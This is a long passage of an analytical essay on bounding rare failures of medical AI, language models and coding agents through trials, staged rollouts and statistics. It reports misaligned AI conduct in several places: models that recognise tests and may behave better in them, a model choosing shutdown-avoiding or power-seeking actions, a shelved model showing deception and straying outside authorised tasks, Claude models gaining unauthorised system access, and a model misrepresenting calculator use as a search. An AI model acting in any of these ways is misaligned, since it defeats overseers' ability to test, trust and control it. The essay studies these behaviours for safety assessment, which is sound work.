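In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first diagnostic AI in any medical specialty to work without a physician reading the images during the visit. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that IDx-DR screens patients for referral to a specialist and does not make the final diagnosis.

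The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Trained operators ran the AI. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the central retina, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the disease. A failure here is an AI result that differed from the reading centre's on whether a patient had more than mild retinopathy.

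The researchers set two thresholds in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that the AI detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it that the AI clears, had to exceed 82.5%.

The reading centre found the disease in 198 patients. The AI's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%), so it missed about 25 of them. Its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates were above their thresholds, but the evidence for specificity is stronger because its whole interval is above the threshold, whereas the trial can't rule out a true sensitivity of 82%.

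Later results depend on how researchers define the disease. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91%, and specificity from 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard. The same system could pass or fail an 85% sensitivity threshold, which is a good reason to choose the standard before the trial starts.

An AI's accuracy also depends on which patients it tests. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* examined people admitted to a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany, who are probably sicker than those in the American trial. Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the chance that a result is wrong would change with how common the disease is. About 24% of the trial's patients had the disease, and at that rate about 4% of the people the AI clears still have it. If only 5% of patients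 had the disease, the figure would be 0.7%.

### Why 900 patients can't rule out a rare harm

The trial could measure sensitivity because the disease was common enough that 198 patients had it. Rarer forms of the disease provide fewer cases to measure. If 20 of the 198 patients had the most dangerous form and the AI detected all 20, its sensitivity for that form could still be as low as 86%.

Loss of sight is rarer still. Suppose one in 100 of the patients whose disease the AI misses loses sight because treatment came too late. The AI misses disease in about 3% of everyone it screens, so about three in 10,000 people screened would lose sight this way. A trial of 900 people would have a 76% chance of including no such patient, even if researchers followed everyone for years. By the rule of three, finding no such patient would show only that the rate was below 33 in 10,000, which is 11 times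 the assumed rate.

Newer trials have similar limits. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival system, with just over 1,200 patients in total. If no patient came to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 25 in 10,000.

Authorising IDx-DR on this evidence was still reasonable. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a later screening may detect what the first one missed, although the same software may miss the disease in the same eye twice. Many patients would otherwise not have been screened. According to an estimate cited in the Karlsburg study, screening and early treatment reduce the risk of blindness from retinopathy by about 56%, and a system that finds 87% of cases should provide much of that benefit. The case for authorisation is weaker for patients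 who would have seen a specialist anyway.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

A wrong prescription can do harm much sooner than a missed referral. Utah is testing prescribing AI through temporary agreements that relax state licensing rules for one company at a time. Its agreement with the company Nolla Health lasts twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The pilot covers only acne treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

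ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages of AI prescribing. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a physician. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

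If none of 100 patients is seriously harmed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious harm is about 3%. If none of 500 is, the bound is about 0.6%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 on average would have a 61% chance of seriously harming none of the 500.

Even these bounds are slightly too low, because two physicians approved the first 100 prescriptions, so those patients' outcomes reflect the physicians as well as the AI. If the 500 include those 100, the AI prescribed alone for 400, and the bound rises to 0.75%.

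Data from 500 patients is enough to measure common, mild harms. Acne creams often irritate the skin, and if 20% of the patients reported irritation, the company would know the true rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. It could then compare that with the rate among dermatologists' patients. But 500 patients are far too few to measure how often the treatment causes severe allergic reactions, or how often the AI mistakes a skin cancer for a pimple.

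For harms caused by the drugs, what doctors already know about them is the better evidence. Nolla calls acne treatment "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". The short list of drugs limits how much damage a wrong choice can do, and that supports the pilot more strongly than the 500 patients do. If the list included isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, a bound of 0.6% would be far too high. The list offers less protection against a missed cancer, because that harm comes from the wrong diagnosis rather than the cream.

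The monthly sample is also a weak check on rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 prescriptions and writes 1,000 a month. A 10% sample would include such a mistake about once every ten months. Physicians would find a mistake sooner if the patient reported a side effect, so the sample matters most for mistakes that patients don't notice.

### An AI that renews prescriptions

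Utah's earlier pilot, with Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers much riskier drugs. The AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and checks a national prescription database. The stages and the drug list come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

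| | Nolla, acne treatments | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | 10% sample each month | 5–10% sample each month |
| Published numerical targets | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events | None in the agreement |
| Upper bound on serious harm after a clean run | 3%, then 0.6% | 1.2%, then 0.24% |

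Doctronic's bounds are lower, but they apply to a list of 191 drugs as a whole. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. If one patient in 50 takes a blood thinner, only 25 of the first 1,250 patients do. Even if none of those 25 bled seriously, the upper bound on the rate of serious bleeding in that group would be about 11%. Some patients bleed even when a doctor has prescribed correctly, so a longer test would need a comparison group. Refusing a renewal is risky too, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke.

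The agreement also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but about four visits (99.2%). Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. It tested advice on new complaints, which is a different task from renewing a blood thinner.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises results from the first five months, which the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations too cautious.

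Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. If the sample was 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% interval for the physicians' agreement with it runs from 86% to 95%. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, while the pilot agreement requires a review of all 1,000 patients. If reviewers found no dangerous mistakes in 100 cases, the upper bound on the rate of such mistakes would be 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 cases.

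Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence about the AI alone, since a physician had authorised every renewal. Doctronic also has to report only the harms it knows about. If it hears of one serious harm in ten, 1,000 patients without a report give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious harm, instead of the 0.3% they would give if it heard of every one.

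### What agreement with a physician shows

Both pilots use agreement with physicians as evidence, but physicians who see an AI's recommendation first may accept it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested gradings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

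Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Neither experiment involved prescription renewals or put a real patient at risk, so the rates may differ in Utah.

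Less careful reviewers can make it easier for a company to meet an agreement target like Nolla's. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers accept all of its correct recommendations and half of its wrong ones. They agree with it 95% of the time, which would meet the target. If a better AI were wrong in only 6% of cases but its reviewers noticed every mistake, they would agree with it 94% of the time, and it would miss the target.

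Doctronic's results suggest that reviewers can also be too strict. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually considered the request unnecessary. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. But getting a second opinion only when the first physician objects can only raise the approval rate. If two physicians each objected to a random 9% of renewals, a company could report that the same AI had 91% of its renewals approved by one physician, 99% by at least one of the two, or 83% by both.

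The 97% does imply that the second physician confirmed about a third of the objections, far more than the 9% expected if objections were random. Some of the AI's recommendations therefore had a problem that two physicians recognised independently.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The reviewers' agreement with each other is a fairer benchmark than 100% agreement, but matching it doesn't show that the AI is as safe as a physician, because some disagreements are more serious than others. Two physicians may disagree about whether a blood test is recent enough, while the AI may occasionally renew a drug that has become dangerous for the patient. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most, but those ratings can't include mistakes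 that the reviewers accepted.

Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer may have no way of knowing about it. The eye trial avoided this problem because the reading centre graded its own, more detailed images. Access to patients' medical records would help Doctronic's reviewers, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make it a condition of the pilot.

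A better test would have physicians question the same patients and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The company could also mix in simulated cases with known mistakes, as with planted faults for safety drivers. It could then use the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch to correct its agreement rate.

Neither method measures what happens to patients afterwards. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective, and a system for reporting adverse events. A randomised trial linked to hospital records could provide some of that evidence. It would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in serious harm from 1% to 2%, and about 235,000 in each group for an increase from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. If Utah is worried about harms that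 rare, it can remove the riskiest drugs from Doctronic's list or keep requiring a physician's approval for them. It has already removed one drug.

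## Can rare failures of language models and AI agents be bounded by testing?

Utah's medical pilots have too few patients to measure rare harms. A company testing a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can run a million queries without putting anyone at risk. But it has to show that failures are much rarer, because people send language models billions of queries a day.

If a developer tests 10,000 typical queries and gets no harmful answers, such as usable instructions for making a poison, the upper bound by the rule of three is three harmful answers per 10,000 queries. A service with a billion queries a day could still give up to 300,000 harmful answers a day. To show with 95% confidence that it gives fewer than one a day on average, the developer would need three billion test queries without a harmful answer. Those answers also have to be checked, and an automated grader that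 wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms.

Even that test would cover only the mix of queries it contained, and the operational profile of a chatbot keeps changing as people find new uses for it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT across several releases. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation.

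Some users try to make a model fail, and they can ask it the same harmful question thousands of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% of them got at least one. Rewording a question can matter even more. One question had about a one in eight million chance of getting a harmful answer from this model, but one of its 25 rewordings had a 28% chance. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard people try to cause failures, which a sample of ordinary queries can't measure.

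### Predicting the worst query from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They start with each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Two queries that both got safe answers could have elicitation probabilities of one in ten and one in a million, and a single answer to each isn't enough to tell them apart. To estimate the probability, they either sample many answers to the same query or calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation.

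A larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, they use extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics that researchers use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

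For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in rarity has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, the worst of 10,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A model that gave no harmful answers in the test could therefore have a serious weakness that someone would find after release.

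The developer can also combine the probabilities. The chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be close to 100% even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time.

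The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same predictions as the 72%, the predictions that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, but those matter for a service that handles a billion queries a day.

In another experiment, they gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions in which it could choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the model's instructions and predicted the highest probability that it would choose such an action across thousands of versions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

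The largest increase in scale that Jones and colleagues tested was about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't change their approach when they failed. The researchers acknowledge these limits. The forecast also depends on just ten queries, so it will miss any especially dangerous type of query that isn't among them.

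### Methods from 2026

Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer, but a model can word the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, using importance sampling. They altered a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, then weighted its answers to correct for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

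They also used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so they only weakly support extrapolating to a billion queries. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid that requirement. They break the path to a rare failure into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities, much as Norden and colleagues did with OpenPilot. They needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But their queries are artificial strings of text, and they warn that the results don't show how often the failure happens in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models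 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Such methods reduce the testing needed to measure rare failures for a given set of queries, but the developer still has to know which queries people will send.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take the queries from real, recent ChatGPT conversations. They remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

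For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, mainly because the test setup differed from the real service. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked therefore had a fairly small effect on the forecasts, at least between similar chatbots. The conversations left out business customers and coding agents, whose use may change more.

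Overall, the forecasts were not clearly better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but did better when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. OpenAI acknowledges that the method also can't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen nearly 5,000 times a day.

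### Models that recognise tests

A bound from testing assumes that the model is as likely to fail in the test as in the same situation in real use. That assumption is wrong if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

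This doesn't show that the model behaves better in tests. The researchers asked it directly, and it often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But if it does behave better in tests, an upper bound on its failure rate based on them could be far too low. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only about 100 of 10,000 clean tests are then evidence about real use, so the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. If the model recognises every test, the record gives no bound. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because a safe model would produce the same clean record.

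Tests that look like real use are a partial solution. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions. Once this simulator had enough information about the original work, a third model could not tell the simulated runs from real ones.

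### Coding agents with and without an outside check

AI agents are language models that take actions, such as editing files or running commands. A task can take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs. In the median run, the fault appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents' record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if errors spread like this, a hundred steps from one task are much weaker evidence than a hundred steps from separate tasks.

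Testing tasks separately can also make an agent look too reliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests. A request counted as failed if the agent's code didn't pass a set of hidden tests. When the agents received requests one at a time, they failed about 5% on average. When each request built on the agent's own earlier work and nobody checked it, they failed 16% to 34%, depending on the model. Only 51% of the chains ended with all the code working.

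Cuadron and Gupta then added a simple supervisor. Whenever a request failed the hidden tests, the agent received a message that something was wrong and had one chance to fix it. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked.

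An estimate based only on the supervised agents would put the failure rate for chains at 41%, but 49% fail without supervision. The difference might be larger with a supervisor who explained the mistake. The agents fixed between a quarter and a half of their failures when the message named the failing test, and between a tenth and a third when it didn't. But a human supervisor would miss some mistakes that the hidden tests catch. Language models were poor substitutes for either a human supervisor or the hidden tests. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

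### How many approvals before an agent acts alone?

People who use agents often approve each risky action at first, then let the agent act alone once it seems reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates how many approvals this should take. Taneja and Weber's company sells software that controls what agents may do. They count a rejected action as a failure and use the exact form of the zero-failure bound. After ten approvals without a rejection, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 25.9%.

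For stricter limits, the agent needs a longer run of approvals. In their proposal, each rejection also resets the count to zero, so the reviewer will usually have to check many more actions than the run contains:

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Approvals needed in a row | Expected number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |

The last column assumes that the agent fails at exactly the tolerable rate. An agent that fails 5% of the time has only a 4.8% chance of completing 59 actions without a rejection, so it needs about 21 attempts on average. Attempts last about 19 actions on average, so the expected total is roughly 392 reviews. An agent that fails 1% of the time needs an average of only 81 reviews.

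The reset also creates a problem that Taneja and Weber don't discuss. An agent that fails 10% of the time, twice the tolerable rate, will eventually get 59 approvals in a row, after about 5,000 reviews on average. If the operator repeats the test until the agent passes, a pass no longer gives 95% confidence. For a 5% limit, the operator could instead plan a single test of 93 reviews that allows one rejection.

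Taneja and Weber acknowledge a more basic problem. The record describes the failure rate when actions are reviewed, but the operator needs the rate without review, and they know of no way to derive it from the record alone. If the reviewer misses half of the bad actions, 59 approvals in a row show only that fewer than about 10% of the agent's actions are bad. Taneja and Weber also point out that an agent's actions are linked, so even 59 may be too few.

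Meeting the limit may not be enough either. An agent with a failure rate of 2% would average 20 mistakes in 1,000 unattended actions. That might be acceptable for writing documentation but not for deleting a company's files. For the most dangerous actions, Taneja and Weber propose that no number of approvals should be enough.

### How developers decide without a measured rate

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how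 often the model would cause harm in real use. Bad behaviour in a test is a reason for concern even if the model might have recognised the test, but passing the same test is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Counting real incidents doesn't easily give a failure rate either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records, and the fourth in records that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Dividing cases by records gives one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120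 million for the last. Neither figure is a good estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because all four cases came from one partner's tests and most of the 481 million records showed no sign of internet access.

Without a measured failure rate, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a qualitative argument that the risk is low, much like a safety case. It claims that severe misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims its developers haven't noticed, is "very unlikely" to affect the model's behaviour across the board. From each of the four arguments for this claim, Anthropic concludes only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and hid its aims might undermine several of them at once, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that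 models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the underlying evidence.

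They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if test results stay the same. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the report, on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had given METR much more access for this review. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

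## How fast should use expand as evidence accumulates?

OpenAI could check its forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour only after people had started using the model, and Waymo could measure its injury crash rate only after its cars had driven millions of miles without a supervisor. A developer that needs evidence from real use can start with limited use and expand it if nothing goes wrong. If the system is unsafe, it will then harm fewer people than it would have in a full launch. The developer still has to decide how far to expand after a period without problems.

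### How large should the next stage be?

A fleet that has driven n miles without injuring anyone could still have an injury rate of up to 3/n per mile, by the rule of three. If it drives another n miles at that rate, it will injure three people on average. To keep the expected number to 0.3 or less, the company must limit the next stage to n/10 miles. This limit is an exposure budget, the amount of operation allowed before somebody reviews the results.

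An assessor with a uniform prior gets less alarming figures. After n clean miles, the chance that the next m miles are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If m equals n, this is about one half, the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini described.

| Size of next stage, relative to clean exposure so far | Expected failures at the upper bound | Chance of at least one failure, uniform prior | Stages needed to increase total exposure tenfold |
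|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| Half | 1.5 | 33% | 6 |
| A tenth | 0.3 | 9% | 25 |
| A hundredth | 0.03 | 1% | 232 |

The second column is more pessimistic because it uses the upper bound, a failure rate at which the fleet would have had only a 5% chance of its clean record. The uniform prior averages over all failure rates, with most weight on those that make the record likely.

Neither calculation uses what people already know about the system, and real programmes often expand much faster. Utah's acne pilot goes from 100 patients to 500. If none of the first 100 is seriously harmed, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is still 3%. At that rate, 12 of the next 400 would be seriously harmed, and a limit of 0.3 expected harms would allow only ten more patients. The larger step is reasonable only because doctors already know that the drugs are low-risk.

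Smaller stages let a company stop after fewer failures, but they don't make the first failure less likely. A fleet that injures someone once per million miles on average could, with luck, drive its first million without an injury. Over the next nine million miles it will almost certainly injure somebody, however the company divides those miles into stages. If the company reviews the results only at the end, the fleet will injure about nine people. If each stage is a tenth of the miles driven so far, and the company stops after the first stage with an injury, the fleet will usually injure only one.

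Stopping in time also depends on detecting faults quickly. If 1,000 robotaxis each cover 50,000 miles a year, and the company takes a week to discover a fault and ground them, they drive almost another million miles with the fault. Some harms, such as blindness after a missed diagnosis, take years to appear, so a month without complaints does not yet show that a stage of deployment caused no harm.

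### Growing confidence from safe operation

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how long a system can keep operating before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. The claim might be that a fleet has a 95% chance of getting through the next year without an accident caused by its software. Supporting this takes much less evidence than showing that the system's failure rate is below the human one, which the paper doesn't try to do.

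They start with one belief, a prior confidence P that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never cause such an accident. As usual in conservative Bayesian inference, they assume the worst about everything else. Suppose the system has operated without an accident for some period and will now operate for k times as long. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period, the chance of an accident-free future is

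[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. With P = 90% and k = 5, that value is 69%, and the result is 94%. A system with such a fault would probably have got through the first period, but has only a 16% chance of getting through one five times as long. A worse fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a milder one would be less likely to cause one soon.

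Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence different claims need. The last column applies to a fleet that adds cars at a constant rate, and gives the time the claim covers as a multiple of the time since the cars started to arrive:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence in no accident | For 95% | For 99% | Time covered if the fleet grows steadily |
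|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% | 9.05 |

With 92% prior confidence, one clean year gives 95% confidence in the next five years if the fleet stays the same size. A steadily growing fleet completes the same amount of operation in less than a year and a half. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years, which supports another ten years with those five. If it then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the ten years fall to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

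The total risk is also limited, however many stages there are. With 92% prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, the chance of any accident over the fleet's whole life is at most 8%, because a system without such faults never causes an accident.

All of this depends heavily on the prior confidence. In another example, a company starts out 80% confident in its test cars and wants to be 90% confident that they will cause no accident. It runs one car for a month, then three, then nine. After 13 car-months, or 130,000 kilometres, the method supports another 390,000 kilometres. The rule of three, which ignores the prior confidence, can't rule out a rate that would cause nine accidents over that distance.

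Prior confidence can be badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, despite expensive development and checking. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong a safety assessment can be.

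The 2022 argument suits a lorry in an open mine or a crane in a factory much better than a robotaxi. A simple safety monitor in a controlled environment could plausibly have no dangerous faults, and its owner can avoid changing it. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing confidence that the failure rate is zero with confidence that it is below some very low limit. This works only while the fleet is too small for that rate to matter. As with the method of Zhao and colleagues, no amount of clean driving can support a rate below that limit without other evidence.

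A single accident also eliminates the confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. But an acceptably safe car that causes an average of one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of causing one in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance by 70 million. The method therefore covers the start of a robotaxi service, but Bishop and colleagues would need to extend it to records with a few accidents to cover later growth.

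### Why repeated attempts weaken a standard

An unsafe system with a 5% chance of passing a test has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A company that expands in stages gives unsafe systems many chances to pass, because it tests one software version after another and can retest those that fail. A system may pass a retest because engineers repaired it or because of luck, and the company can't tell which from the retest alone.

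A system can also get worse through a series of updates that each meet the approval standard. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies an FDA proposal to let companies update medical AI under rules agreed in advance. In the paper's model, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and not much worse on any other. Small losses can then add up, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". For example, if each update may lower sensitivity by at most one percentage point, ten updates that each lower it by 0.8 points while slightly improving specificity would all be acceptable, but together they would take a system from 87% sensitivity to 79%.

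In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep was common under simple approval rules. They prevented most of it by limiting errors over the whole series of updates and comparing each update with earlier approved versions as well as the latest. They used "alpha-investing", in which each test uses up part of an allowance for errors and each approval restores some of it. These rules still approved most of the good updates, but the simulated patient population didn't change over time. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), such limits on errors are guaranteed only if the data don't change over time.

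The simplest error budget divides the 5% equally among the planned tests, so each of ten tests gets 0.5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 5.3, and each test needs 77% more clean miles. A company that doesn't know how many tests it will need can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. If p is the highest acceptable failure rate, the first test needs 3.7/p clean miles, and each later test needs 0.7/p more than the one before.

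Checking the results during a test and stopping when they look good is another kind of repeated attempt. Sequential tests allow for this. Suppose a company wants to show that its injury rate is below RAND's human figure of 0.77 per million miles, here called h, and expects it to be about half that. After n miles and k injuries, the record is more likely at the lower rate than at the human one by a factor of

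e^(hn/2) / 2ᵏ

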